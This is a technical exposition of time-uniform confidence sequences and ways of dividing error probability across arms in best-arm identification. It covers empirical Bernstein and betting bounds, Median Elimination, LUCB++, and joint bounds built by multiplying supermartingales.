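Howard and colleagues prove that exp(λS_n − g(λ)V_n) is a supermartingale for 0 ≤ λ < 1, where g(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ. The proof is short:

1. An inequality due to Fan, Grama and Liu states that exp(λy − g(λ)y²) ≤ 1 + λy for every y ≥ −1.
2. Set y = X − P and take expectations given the past. The right-hand side becomes 1 − λ(P − μ).
3. Multiply both sides by exp(λ(P − μ)). The left-hand side becomes the expected factor for the next reward. The right-hand side is at most 1, because 1 − u ≤ exp(−u) for every u.

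For small λ, g(λ) is close to λ²/2, so V_n takes the place of n times the variance. Poor predictions widen the interval, but it stays valid.

Howard and colleagues give an explicit 95% radius. With V the larger of V_n and 1, it is

( 1.7 · √( V · (ln ln(2V) + 3.8) ) + 3.4 · ln ln(2V) + 13 ) / n.

For an arm that pays 1 with probability 0.01, V_n is near 99 after 10,000 pulls and the radius is about 0.0058, roughly a third of the normal mixture's 0.0164. For a fair coin after the same number of pulls, the radius is about 0.023, wider than the mixture's. The 13/n term widens the radius most when n is small. After 100 pulls of a fair coin, the radius is 0.37.

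Dropping that term and putting the estimated variance into the normal mixture can make the intervals miss the true mean too often. Howard and colleagues found this in 1,000 simulated runs of 100,000 observations each, when rewards of 1 had probability 0.01. An arm like that has a 37% chance of giving no reward in its first 100 pulls, which leaves its estimated variance close to zero. The empirical Bernstein interval kept its guarantee and was only slightly wider than the faulty one at large sample sizes. On a skewed three-point distribution, where the variance is hard to infer from the mean, it was the only valid method tested that gave a narrow interval.

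**Betting.** The first step of that proof replaces 1 + λy with something smaller. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, avoid the loss by using the product itself. For each candidate mean q, imagine a gambler with capital 1 who multiplies it by

1 + λ_i (X_i − q)

at the i-th reward. The gambler chooses λ_i from earlier rewards, within limits that keep the capital non-negative. If q is the true mean, the expected factor is 1, so by Ville's inequality the capital ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. The confidence set contains every q against which the gambler has not yet made that much. To cover both directions, the gambler bets half the starting capital on a mean above q and half on a mean below.

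Suppose every reward is 0.6 and the candidate is 0.5. If half the capital is bet with λ = 1 and half with λ = −1, the first half grows by 10% per reward, and total capital passes 20 after 39 rewards. Hoeffding's radius at δ = 0.05 does not shrink to 0.1 until n = 185, even for a sample size fixed in advance. The drawback is computation, because the set usually has no formula and each update generally must revisit all past rewards for every candidate q. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also give a closed-form empirical Bernstein version that chooses a new λ_i for each reward. It is centred on a weighted average and assumes the mean stays constant.

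### The newest constructions

Chugg and Ramdas (2025), in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*, remove both restrictions. They exchange the roles of λ and the prediction error and show that

E[ exp( λ(X − μ) − λ² · g(|X − P|) ) ] ≤ 1 for −1 ≤ λ ≤ 1 and P < 1.

λ now appears only as λ and λ², as in Hoeffding's case, so the method of mixtures gives an explicit interval around the ordinary sample mean. The interval also covers the running average of a drifting mean. In the paper's experiments, it was narrower than the closed-form interval of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas from roughly 500 to 1,000 observations onwards, and wider before that. The iterated-logarithm bound of Howard and colleagues became narrower than this interval only at extremely large sample sizes.

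The limiting width is √( 2E[g(|X − μ|)] · ln n / n ), whereas the width of a comparable sequence that uses the true standard deviation σ is σ√(ln n / n). The gap depends on the distribution. In the limit, the new interval is 3.5% wider for rewards of 0.4 and 0.6 with equal probability, and 24% wider for a fair coin. For an arm whose reward is 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, it is 2.7 times as wide, because g grows rapidly as its argument approaches 1. The method therefore works better for rewards that stay close to their mean than for rare successes.

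Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means*, study unbounded rewards of known sub-Gaussian scale s. The usual interval has half-width s√(2 ln(2/δ)/n), which is too wide if the true standard deviation σ is below s. It's too wide even if σ = s, because √(2 ln(2/δ)) exceeds the normal quantile (2.72 against 1.96 at δ = 0.05). For the same reason, Hoeffding's radius for a fair coin is wider than the normal approximation's.

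Their interval removes both excesses in the limit and is valid at every finite n. It adapts to the variance through a supermartingale that uses the observed squared deviations, and s enters mainly through a term in |λ|³, which becomes negligible as n grows. At n = 1,000 the interval was about 0.77 times as wide as the usual one when σ = s/2, 0.63 times as wide when σ = s/4, and slightly wider than the usual one when σ = s. At δ = 0.05 the limiting ratios for the first two cases are much lower, at 0.36 and 0.18.

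That interval requires a sample size fixed in advance, so it cannot be used at a data-dependent count. For such counts, they construct a confidence sequence whose half-width approaches σ√(2 ln ln n / n), the smallest that the law of the iterated logarithm allows. At n = 10,000 and σ = s/2, this sequence was about half as wide as the normal mixture. They also extend both results to heavy-tailed rewards for which only a bound on some moment of order above 2 is known.

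### Choosing between these bounds and a union bound

The shares δ/(n(n+1)) remain the simplest choice for a proof about growth rates. Stitching is worth the extra work when the theorem must give the ln ln n rate explicitly. Howard and colleagues advise against using their stitched formula in practice unless a simple closed form is essential.

When the numerical width matters, the normal mixture is a better default. It needs only one formula and one constant, with no horizon. It can be narrower than a union bound over even a few planned looks. Suppose a clinic will look five times between 100 and 1,000 patients and needs a one-sided bound at δ = 0.05. Splitting δ equally among the looks makes each radius 1.24 times the fixed-sample value. The one-sided mixture with ρ = 15 has a radius between 1.14 and 1.22 times the fixed-sample value over the whole range, and the clinic may look as often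 as it likes. With four looks or fewer, the equal split is narrower at some of the sample sizes.

A union bound also has the advantage of working with any fixed-sample interval, including exact ones for which no convenient supermartingale exists. But the shares have to decrease slowly. If each new observation gets half the share of the one before, Hoeffding's one-sided radius never falls below 0.58. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that this failure to converge is general when shares shrink exponentially and looks are evenly spaced.

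For 0/1 rewards, the uniform average over p is nearly as simple as the normal mixture and gives much narrower intervals when the mean is near 0 or 1. For other bounded rewards with a small variance, an empirical Bernstein sequence is convenient, and betting is worth the extra computing time when observations are hard to obtain.

Kueffner and colleagues faced that last situation in software that estimates the probability of reaching a goal in a system with unknown transition probabilities. Most earlier tools reused the full δ each time they recomputed their intervals, which invalidated their correctness proofs. The new implementation uses confidence sequences and needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous state of the art. Part of that reduction comes from a redesigned sampling procedure and a test that bounds the final value directly, so narrower intervals alone would reduce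 the number of samples by less than a factor of 50.

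## Dividing the error probability among the arms

A time-uniform bound holds for one arm at every sample size. An algorithm that compares K arms relies on K such bounds at once, and the chance that at least one fails can grow with K. The standard remedy is to divide δ among the arms.

### Equal shares

Give each arm the error probability δ/K and build its time-uniform interval at that level. Let A_i be the event that the mean of arm i's tape ever leaves its interval. By the union bound,

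P(A_1 ∪ … ∪ A_K) ≤ K · δ/K = δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's interval therefore contains that arm's true mean at every sample size, including the random sample sizes N_1(t), …, N_K(t) in every round. If the interval was built by assigning error probability δ/(n(n+1)) to each sample size n, that share becomes δ/(K·n(n+1)) for each arm.

The union bound holds whether or not the arms are independent, and assuming independence would hardly narrow the intervals. For K independent arms, the exact share of the error probability per arm is 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/K). With K = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.0000513 instead of the union bound's 0.00005, which shrinks Hoeffding's radius by about 0.1%.

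For the one-sided fixed-sample radius at δ = 0.05, equal shares have this price:

| Arms K | ln(K/δ) | Radius, relative to one arm | Observations per arm for the same radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.33 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 7.6 | 1.59 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 1.82 | 3.3 |

Dividing the error probability among the arms widens a radius by a smaller factor if the radius already covers every sample size. For the normal mixture with ρ = 100, increasing the number of arms from one to 1,000 raises the radius at n = 10,000 from 0.0164 to 0.0248, a factor of 1.5.

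Equal shares are still the usual choice in 2026. Nguyen and Dam (2026), in *Sharp Non-Asymptotic Analysis of the Penalized Challenger in β-EB-TCI for Bernoulli Bandits*, study a rule that repeatedly compares the current leader with one challenger. Their proof takes a bound for one arm at every count, applies it to each arm at level η/K, adds the failure probabilities and only then substitutes the adaptive counts. With probability at least 1 − η, every arm then satisfies

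N_i(t) · d(sample mean of arm i, μ_i) ≤ c · ( ln(K/η) + ln ln(et) )

in every round once each arm has been pulled, where d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and c is a constant.

Sometimes an arm needs more than one interval. In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for the best of K service configurations, such as chatbot variants. A language model scores every case cheaply, and human experts audit some of the cases. An arm's mean is the average score plus the average correction from the audits, and each part has its own confidence sequence at level δ/(2K). The extra split adds ln 2, about 0.7, to ln(K/δ). They attribute the ln K in their cost bound to this division of δ.

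### Unequal shares

Any shares δ_1, …, δ_K that add up to at most δ give the same guarantee, provided the analyst fixes them before seeing the rewards. For example, a clinic comparing a standard treatment with 999 new ones can assign δ/2 to the standard treatment and δ/1,998 to each new one. At δ = 0.05, the standard treatment's radius is then 39% smaller than under equal shares, while the others are only 3% larger. This division works well if every comparison involves the standard treatment.

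A proof may also need only one side of each interval. Simchowitz, Jamieson and Recht (2017) use this fact in the LUCB++ algorithm in *The Simulator*. Like its predecessor LUCB, LUCB++ repeatedly pulls the leader and the challenger with the highest upper limit, and stops when the leader's lower limit is above every other arm's upper limit. It computes the leader's lower limit at level δ/(2(K − 1)) and each challenger's upper limit at δ/2.

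The challengers' levels alone add up to far more than δ, but most of those failures are harmless. To stop with the wrong arm, the algorithm must find an inferior arm whose lower limit is above the best arm's upper limit. That can happen only in two ways:

- The best arm's upper limit falls below its true mean. This concerns a single arm, so its probability is at most δ/2.
- The lower limit of some inferior arm rises above that arm's true mean. There are K − 1 such arms, so the probability is at most (K − 1) · δ/(2(K − 1)) = δ/2.

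With 1,000 arms and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 3.7 for each challenger and 10.6 for the leader, compared with 9.9 for every arm under equal shares. To find the best m arms instead of one, the algorithm uses level δ/(2(K − m)) for each of the m leaders and δ/(2m) for each challenger.

Simchowitz and colleagues tested this on normal rewards with variance 1, where five arms had mean 0.75 and the rest had mean 0.25. LUCB with equal shares needed about as many samples as LUCB++ for 10 arms, 1.5 times as many for 1,000, and 2.1 times as many for 100,000. The stopping rule of Ao and colleagues also compares the leader's lower limit with the other arms' upper limits, so its answer would stay correct with the same unequal shares, but the intervals would no longer cover all the means simultaneously.

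### Arms that join during the run

If new arms can arrive without limit, the j-th arm can receive a share of δ/(j(j+1)), and the shares add up to at most δ. At δ = 0.05, the logarithm of 1/share for the thousandth arm is 16.8, compared with 9.9 under equal shares for 1,000 arms. This makes its fixed-sample radius 30% wider. If the analyst knows an upper limit on the number of arms, it is better to reserve an equal share for each possible arm, and the error guarantee still holds if some shares go unused.

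Results from other arms may determine when a new arm arrives and which treatment it is. Given everything observed before the arm arrives, its rewards are still fresh draws, so its interval fails with probability at most its share of the error probability. But if a laboratory adds a drug because it did well in a pilot study, the drug's sample mean must exclude the pilot results.

Giving each new arm δ/K, where K is the current number of arms, repeats the mistake of giving sample size n the share δ/n. With 1,000 arms and δ = 0.05, the union bound on the total error probability is 0.37. Widening the older intervals each time an arm arrives does not fix this, because they could already have failed before they were widened.

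### The largest of K errors

The ln K term is unavoidable for anyone who reports the sample mean of whichever arm looks best. If all K arms have the same mean and the same number of rewards, the error in the reported mean is the largest of the K errors.

Let Z_1, …, Z_K be standard normal variables and M their maximum. For any s > 0,

exp(s·E[M]) ≤ E[exp(sM)] ≤ E[exp(sZ_1)] + … + E[exp(sZ_K)] = K · exp(s²/2).

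The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second holds because exp(sM) is one of the terms in the sum. Taking logarithms gives E[M] ≤ ln K/s + s/2. The best choice, s = √(2 ln K), yields

E[M] ≤ √(2 ln K).

If the errors are independent, the maximum is about this large. A standard normal variable exceeds x with probability exp(−x²/2), apart from a smaller factor, so K draws typically include one above x if x²/2 is somewhat below ln K. For K = 1,000, the bound is 3.7 and the exact expectation is 3.2.

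In the earlier example of three treatments that each succeed half the time, the highest sample mean averaged about 0.54 with 100 patients per treatment. With 1,000 such treatments, it averages about 0.66. The one-sided radius for a single arm is 0.122 at δ = 0.05, and an interval with that radius around the winner's mean is almost certain to miss 0.5. Giving each arm an equal share of δ increases the radius to 0.223, which is large enough. If the arms are independent, each must have an error probability of almost exactly δ/K for the winner's interval to fail with probability δ, so a better proof could not remove the logarithm. If the algorithm also chooses when to report, the interval must be wider still.

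The clinic can avoid the logarithm by treating 100 new patients with the winning treatment and reporting only their results. The arm and the sample size are then fixed before the new rewards arrive, so the radius of 0.122 is valid. Some regret analyses also avoid the logarithm, because they add up expected losses arm by arm and don't require all the intervals to hold at once.

### Median Elimination

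An arm is ε-optimal if its mean is within ε of the best mean. An algorithm can find such an arm without accurately estimating the mean of every arm. Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006) ask in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning Problems* how many samples an algorithm needs to return an ε-optimal arm with probability at least 1 − δ.

Their naive algorithm pulls every arm equally often and returns the one with the highest sample mean. An arm that is not ε-optimal can overtake the best arm only if its own mean is at least ε/2 too high or the best arm's mean is at least ε/2 too low. With n pulls per arm, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability by 2 exp(−nε²/2). A union bound over the arms then requires

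n = (2/ε²) · ln(2K/δ),

for a total of order (K/ε²) ln(K/δ). The algorithm as printed uses 4/ε², twice what its proof needs.

Median Elimination removes K from the logarithm. It starts with all K arms, ε_1 = ε/4 and δ_1 = δ/2. Phase j has three steps:

1. Pull each remaining arm (4/ε_j²) · ln(3/δ_j) times and average only these new rewards.
2. Drop the arms whose averages are below the median.
3. Set ε_{j+1} = ¾ε_j and δ_{j+1} = ½δ_j, and continue until one arm remains.

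The key claim is that, with probability at least 1 − δ_j, some arm that survives phase j has a mean within ε_j of the best mean among the arms that entered it. Let s be the number of arms that entered the phase and b the best of them. An arm is bad if its mean is more than ε_j below b's.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of b is more than ε_j/2 too low with probability at most δ_j/3. If that does not happen, a bad arm can overtake b only if its average is at least ε_j/2 too high, which also has probability at most δ_j/3. The expected number of bad arms with such an error is at most sδ_j/3. By Markov's inequality, the probability that at least s/2 bad arms have such an error is at most 2δ_j/3.

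In all other runs, fewer than half the arms are both bad and ahead of b. If the algorithm drops b, the survivors make up at least half the arms and are all ahead of b, so at least one survivor is not bad. The total failure probability for the phase is δ_j/3 + 2δ_j/3 = δ_j.

The algorithm only requires that fewer than half of the bad arms overtake b. Markov's inequality bounds the probability that this fails, and s cancels in the bound. A union bound would require that no bad arm overtakes b, which becomes harder to guarantee as s grows.

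The losses ε/4, 3ε/16, … add up to at most ε, and the error probabilities δ/2, δ/4, … to at most δ. From one phase to the next, the number of arms halves while 1/ε_j² grows by a factor of 16/9. Apart from the logarithm, the work therefore falls by a factor of 8/9 per phase, and the total number of pulls is at most about

(K/ε²) · (576 ln(3/δ) + 3,594).

This is of order (K/ε²) ln(1/δ). The fixed-sample inequality is enough, as it was for Successive Rejects, because each phase has a preset number of pulls per arm and uses only new rewards.

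For eight arms, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the schedule is as follows:

| Phase | Arms | ε_j | δ_j | Pulls per arm | Total pulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 7,660 | 61,280 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0375 | 0.0125 | 15,590 | 62,360 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.0281 | 0.00625 | 31,220 | 62,440 |

Median Elimination uses 186,080 pulls in total, while the naive algorithm needs 289 per arm, or 2,312 in all. The proof of Median Elimination would still work with half the pulls, but even then its bound at δ = 0.05 falls below the naive one only when there are more than 10^600 arms. Median Elimination matters as a proof that the logarithm of the number of arms is not inherent in the problem, but in practice the naive algorithm needs far fewer pulls.

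Simulations confirm this. In *Best-arm Identification Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits in the Fixed Confidence Setting*, Jamieson and Nowak tested exponential-gap elimination, which uses Median Elimination as a subroutine. Although its growth rate is nearly optimal, it barely did better than sampling all arms equally with a good stopping rule.

Jamieson and Nowak also identify where the extra ln K comes from in simpler elimination algorithms. These compare every arm with the one that has the highest sample mean, whose error tends to be unusually large. Median Elimination supplies a reference arm with a smaller error. Running lil'UCB, with its stopping rule based on pull counts, at level δ instead of δ/K also removes the factor. The proof then needs more care because it no longer assumes that every confidence interval contains its arm's true mean.

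### Which arms need the extra samples

Simchowitz and colleagues ask what any algorithm must spend to find the single best arm at a moderate error probability such as 0.05. In their setting, the algorithm may know the list of means but not which arm has which mean. For normal rewards with variance 1, the expected total number of pulls, averaged over random labellings of the arms, is at least a constant times

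max{ ln(1/δ)/Δ_min², Σ 1/Δ_i² },

where the sum runs over all arms except the best and Δ_min is the smallest gap. Earlier lower bounds, which describe the limit as δ tends to zero, give only the term with ln(1/δ) in this setting. If all gaps are similar, that term dominates only once δ is below about e^(−K). For 100 arms this is less than 10^(−43), so the limit says little about an experiment with δ = 0.05.

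The proof takes the reward tapes of the best arm and an inferior arm b, and considers a second problem in which the two arms are swapped. In both problems, a "simulator" replaces every entry after the first τ on both tapes with draws from the best arm's distribution. The two simulated problems then differ only in the first τ entries, so if τ is small, no algorithm can reliably tell them apart. But a correct algorithm must give different answers to the two original problems, so it must sometimes read past entry τ on the inferior arm's tape, where the simulated rewards differ from the real ones.

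A harder argument produces the logarithm. Order the arms from best to worst, and let Δ_j be the gap of the j-th. For δ up to 1/16, the best arm's expected count is at least a constant times

the largest value of ln(j/δ)/Δ_j² over j = 2, …, K.

If all the gaps equal Δ, this bound is ln(K/δ)/Δ². After n pulls of each arm, the highest sample mean among the inferior arms is about √(2 ln K/n) above its true mean, so that arm can look as good as the best arm until n reaches about 2 ln K/Δ². The bound applies only to the number of pulls of the best arm, and LUCB++ achieves it up to constants and doubly logarithmic factors when the gaps are equal. The total number of pulls then has one term with ln(K/δ) and K − 1 terms with ln(1/δ).

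When few arms are close to the best, K hardly matters. Suppose the runner-up among 1,000 arms has a gap of 0.1 and the rest have gaps of 0.5. At δ = 0.05, the expression is 369 for j = 2 and 40 for j = 1,000. Simchowitz and colleagues describe this as a union bound that depends on the instance and gives more weight to arms near the top.

They also show why an allocation fixed in advance wastes samples. If K − 1 arms are equally inferior, then for every j there is a set of at least j arms, including the best, that each need on the order of ln(K/j)/Δ² pulls. The inferior arms in that set are those that happened to look good, so only an adaptive rule can find them. A fixed allocation would have to give every arm the extra factor of ln K. As printed, the theorem multiplies by a divergence where it should divide. Its logarithm is also positive only for more than 65,536 arms, so the result is mainly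 qualitative.

### Problem rank

Some stopping rules combine the evidence from several arms instead of comparing separate intervals. For every set of means λ that would make the current answer wrong, the generalized likelihood ratio rule computes

Σ_i N_i(t) · d(sample mean of arm i, λ_i),

which is large when the data fit λ poorly. It stops when the smallest of these values exceeds a threshold. Kaufmann and Koolen give a threshold that works for any question about the K means:

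3 Σ_i ln(1 + ln N_i(t)) + K · 𝒯( ln(1/δ)/K ),

where 𝒯(x) is an explicit function that grows like x when x is large. K is now a multiplier, which is worse than a logarithm, because the threshold allows for errors in all K arms at once.

To find the best arm, we don't need that much protection. If the rule wrongly prefers arm a to the best arm, the deviations of those two arms alone must have exceeded the threshold. A union bound over the K − 1 possible pairs gives

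6 ln(1 + ln(t/2)) + 2 · 𝒯( ln((K − 1)/δ)/2 ).

With ten arms pulled 1,000 times each, the terms that cover every sample size add up to 62 in the general threshold and 13.5 in the pairwise threshold.

A problem has rank R if the means that contradict any given answer form a finite union of sets, each of which restricts only R arms. Finding the best arm has rank 2. Finding the product with the largest profit, when revenue and cost are separate arms, has rank 4. Choosing the best first move in a two-move game, where each player has L options, has rank L + 1, although there are L² outcomes to sample. R replaces the number of arms as the multiplier, but a logarithm of the number of wrong answers remains.

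The lower threshold guarantees a correct answer but does not give a joint confidence region, because the set of means whose combined deviation stays below the threshold can exclude the true means with probability above δ.

Combining arms helps when the quantity of interest depends on all of them. For a weighted sum of the K means, a union bound gives an interval whose width is the sum of the separate widths. Kaufmann and Koolen's joint bound can give an interval narrower by a factor of up to √K when δ is very small.

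Nguyen and Dam use a simpler pairwise threshold from earlier work:

ln(1/δ) + 2 ln(1 + t/2) + 2 + ln(K − 1).

For 1,000 arms, a million rounds and δ = 0.05, it equals 38.1, of which the number of arms contributes 6.9 and the number of rounds contributes 26.2.

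## Making the bound hold for every allocation rule

Dividing δ among the arms produces intervals that all contain their true means at once with probability at least 1 − δ. A report often concerns only one arm at one moment. If the analyst names that arm and its sample size before seeing any data, a single fixed-sample interval is enough. But if the data may determine both in any way, the reported interval is guaranteed to contain its mean only with the probability that every interval in the collection does.

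### The worst rule reports an interval that failed

Let C_{i,t} be the interval for arm i after round t, with K arms and T rounds. An arm without data gets the interval [0,1]. A selector is any procedure that looks at the data and picks one arm I and one round τ to report. Shihab and Habib (2026), in *The Cost of Adaptivity*, state the equivalence as an equation. For any true means,

P(every C_{i,t} contains μ_i) = the smallest value, over all selectors, of P(C_{I,τ} contains μ_I).

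The proof is short:

1. If every interval contains its mean, so does the selected one. The left side is therefore at most the right side.
2. Consider the selector that goes through the rounds in order and reports the first interval that misses its mean, or arm 1's interval in round T if none does. Its interval contains the mean only when every interval does, so its probability of being right equals the left side.

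The selector in step 2 uses only the data observed so far, so its τ is a stopping time. A bound that protects against an analyst who stops the experiment at a bad moment therefore protects equally well against one who searches the complete record with hindsight. For a single arm, this is the result of Zhao and colleagues on unknown stopping rules.

Like the first-crossing sampler, the worst selector depends on the unknown true means, but an analyst can use it by accident. Suppose an analyst compares the recovery rates of ten new drugs with the standard rate of 0.6 and reports the first drug whose interval excludes 0.6. If all ten drugs have a true rate of exactly 0.6, the analyst is using the worst selector.

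The loss can be large even without repeated looks. If ten independent arms each have an exact 95% interval at a preset count, all ten intervals hold with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the worst selector is wrong in about 40% of experiments. With 100 arms, it is wrong in more than 99%.

In a bandit, the allocation rule also affects which intervals the data produce. Let F_{i,n} be the event that arm i's interval fails after n entries of its reward tape. By the inclusion argument, no allocation rule can produce a failure unless one of these events occurs. Conversely, suppose the intervals matter only up to n_max pulls per arm and there is time for K · n_max rounds. A rule can then pull arm 1 until its interval fails or its count reaches n_max, do the same with arm 2, and so on. This rule finds a failure whenever there is one, so the intervals are valid under every allocation rule exactly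 when all K · n_max of them hold together.

Requiring every interval up to count T to hold is slightly stricter than necessary when there are only T rounds in total. One run reads only T of the KT tape entries, so it may never reach a failure further along a tape. A known algorithm may also be far from the worst rule. Successive Rejects is one example, and its proof needs only the fixed-sample inequality.

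### A fixed tolerance and a minimum count

Some proofs only need every sample mean to lie within a fixed tolerance ε of its true mean. Suppose the allocation rule must pull each arm at least m times but is otherwise unrestricted. The bound is then weakest at m pulls, and extending it to cover all larger counts doesn't weaken it further.

For one arm's tape, the exponential supermartingale is L_n = exp(λS_n − λ²n/8), where S_n is the sum of the first n centred rewards. Setting λ = 4ε, the value that optimises Hoeffding's fixed-sample bound, gives L_n = exp(4εS_n − 2ε²n).

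1. Suppose the sample mean is at least ε too high at some n ≥ m. Then S_n ≥ nε, so L_n ≥ exp(4nε² − 2nε²) = exp(2nε²).
2. Because n ≥ m, this is at least exp(2mε²).
3. By Ville's inequality, L_n ever reaches exp(2mε²) with probability at most exp(−2mε²).

Taking λ = −4ε gives the same bound for means that are too low. A union bound over both directions and all K arms yields

P(some arm's mean is ever off by ε or more after at least m pulls) ≤ 2K exp(−2mε²).

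For K = 10, ε = 0.1 and m = 400, the right-hand side is 20 · exp(−8), or about 0.007. The minimum counts take up 4,000 rounds. After that, the rule may allocate any number of further rounds in any way.

The right-hand side is the same bound that Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over arms give when every count is fixed at m. A union bound over the counts m, m + 1, m + 2, … would be much looser. With ε = 0.1, its terms sum to about 50 times the first, which raises the total from 0.007 to 0.34. The supermartingale argument avoids this sum because the same λ works for every count. Howard and colleagues use similar line-crossing arguments to recover two theorems that David Blackwell published in 1997.

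Solving for m gives the minimum count for a chosen error probability:

m ≥ ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²).

With ten arms, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, each arm needs 300 pulls, the same number as under a fixed plan.

The algorithm has to enforce this minimum, for example by pulling every arm m times at the start. UCB alone may pull a poor arm far fewer times, and the bound then covers only the arms that have reached m pulls. The tolerance also stays at ε however often an arm is pulled, so an analysis that needs narrower intervals for larger counts has to use a radius that depends on the count. Regret analyses of that kind have a different worst case, in which the rounds are split equally among the arms.

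### Arm-count pairs or whole allocation vectors

After T rounds, the counts form an allocation vector (N_1, …, N_K) whose entries add up to T, and the rule may produce any such vector. For separate intervals, it is unnecessary and very wasteful to prove the bound for each vector and add up the failure probabilities.

With K = 10 and T = 1,000, there are about 3 × 10²¹ allocation vectors (logarithm 49) but only 10,000 pairs of an arm and a count (logarithm 9.2). Whether arm 3's interval fails after 100 pulls depends only on the first 100 entries of its own tape. The sum over pairs counts that event once, while the sum over vectors counts it again for every way of distributing the other 900 pulls.

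At δ = 0.05, the two-sided radius for an arm with 100 pulls is √(ln(2 · 10,000/δ)/200) ≈ 0.254 with pairs. With vectors, the radius is 0.526, where the logarithm also includes a factor of ten for the arms. An arm would then need over four times as many pulls to reach the same radius as with pairs. The gap widens as arms are added, because the logarithm of the number of pairs is ln K + ln T, while the logarithm of the number of vectors grows roughly in proportion to K.

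The normal mixture with ρ = 100 gives a slightly tighter bound than the pairs. At level δ/10 per arm, its radius after 100 pulls is 0.238, and it doesn't require a horizon.

Counting vectors makes sense when the event depends on several counts at once. Such an event can occur even when each arm's own interval holds.

### Statements about several arms at once

A clinic may want to know the average success rate of ten treatments, or the difference between two of them. In general, the target is a weighted sum Σ c_i μ_i, and the estimate is the same weighted sum of the sample means. If the counts n_i are fixed in advance and the arms' rewards are independent, the error is sub-Gaussian with scale ½√(Σ c_i²/n_i). The half-width is then

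√( ½ · ln(2/δ) · Σ c_i²/n_i ).

For the average of ten means with 100 pulls each, the width is 0.043. The same width applies if the rule chooses only the order of the pulls and every arm is certain to end with 100 pulls, because the final estimate then uses the same tape entries regardless of the order.

When the rule also chooses the counts, the simplest method is to multiply each arm's radius by the absolute value of its weight and add the results. If every arm has the mixture radius of 0.238, the half-width for the average is also 0.238. This is more than five times the fixed-count width, because it allows for all ten errors reaching their limits in the same direction.

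Some allowance of this kind is necessary. A rule can pull arm 1 until its sample mean is at least one standard error too high, then do the same with each of the other nine arms. If the counts end up about equal, the average of the ten sample means will be too high by about √10, or 3.2, of its own standard errors. An error that large is rare with fixed counts, but this rule produces it by making all ten errors positive.

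**Multiplying supermartingales.** Kaufmann and Koolen handle all the arms at once by taking one mixture process per arm and multiplying these processes together. The normal mixture gives the simplest version. Let E_i be the error of arm i's sample mean, and write N_i for N_i(t).

1. Arm i's normal mixture equals √(ρ/(N_i + ρ)) · exp(2N_i²E_i²/(N_i + ρ)) for rewards in [0,1]. Multiply these over all arms.
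2. Each round changes only the factor of the arm that the rule pulls. Given the past, the expected new value of this factor is at most its present value, so the product is a supermartingale that starts at 1. This is true under any allocation rule.
3. By Ville's inequality, the product stays below 1/δ in every round with probability at least 1 − δ. Taking logarithms gives

Σ 2N_i²E_i²/(N_i + ρ) ≤ B, where B = ln(1/δ) + ½ Σ ln(1 + N_i/ρ).

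4. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a bound on the weighted error:

|Σ c_i E_i| ≤ √( ½ · B · Σ c_i²(N_i + ρ)/N_i² ).

In the example with ρ = 100, B is 6.5 and the half-width is 0.080, a third of the sum of the armwise radii. The bound holds for all rounds and all weights simultaneously, so the analyst can choose the weights after seeing the data.

The armwise intervals form a box of plausible means, while the joint bound gives an ellipsoid. The width of the box's interval for an average depends on the corner where all ten means are at their upper limits, and the ellipsoid excludes that corner.

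The ellipsoid is a poor choice for a single arm. After 10,000 pulls of each of the ten arms, it gives a radius of 0.036 for one mean, compared with 0.020 from dividing δ among the arms. As a compromise, Kaufmann and Koolen allow an analyst to divide δ among several groups of arms, including single arms and the full set, and use whichever bound is narrowest. The ellipsoid can improve on separate intervals by up to a factor of √K because, at equal counts, it replaces the sum of the weights' absolute values with the square root of the sum of their squares. However, it also multiplies the ln ln term, which is needed to cover every count, by K.

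**Evidence from neighbouring arms.** Joint bounds are also useful when the means are related. *Lipschitz Bandits* (Magureanu, Combes and Proutiere, 2014) studies arms at known positions on a line, where the means of two arms differ by at most a constant times the distance between them. An arm with a very high mean must have neighbours with high means too, so low rewards from the neighbours are evidence that the arm's mean is not very high. The paper's algorithms add up this evidence over all the arms before choosing which one to try.

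The proof needs a bound on the sum of N_i · d(sample mean of arm i, μ_i), where d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and only arms whose sample mean is too low contribute. For rewards of 0 or 1, any allocation rule that uses only past data, and any x ≥ K + 1, Magureanu and colleagues show that the sum reaches x at round T with probability at most

e^(K+1−x) · ( ⌈x ln T⌉ · x/K )^K.

We would expect the exponent K from peeling every arm at once, which amounts to a union bound over coarse allocation vectors. Each arm needs a number of blocks proportional to ln T, so the number of combinations of blocks across the K arms is that number to the power K. *Unimodal Bandits without Smoothness* (2014) states a version with the same right-hand side that covers every round up to T.

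With ten arms, T = 1,000 and an error probability of 0.05, the threshold x is about 103. The algorithms of Magureanu and colleagues use a threshold of ln t + (3K + 1) ln ln t in round t. With ten arms, the first term is 14 and the second is 81 in round one million. The second term grows more slowly but stays larger until about round 10⁶⁸.

These are the half-widths for the average of ten means, with 100 pulls of each arm and δ = 0.05:

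| Bound | Half-width |
|---|---|
| Counts fixed in advance | 0.043 |
| Product of normal mixtures, ρ = 100 | 0.080 |
| Union over all allocation vectors, round 1,000 only | 0.163 |
| Kaufmann and Koolen, normal rewards with standard deviation 1/2 | 0.174 |
| Magureanu and colleagues, upper limit only | 0.227 |
| Sum of armwise mixture radii | 0.238 |

Even the crude union bound over 3 × 10²¹ vectors gives a narrower interval than the armwise radii, although it was much worse for separate arms. It is narrower here because it uses the fixed-count width for each vector, which accounts for the partial cancellation of errors between arms.

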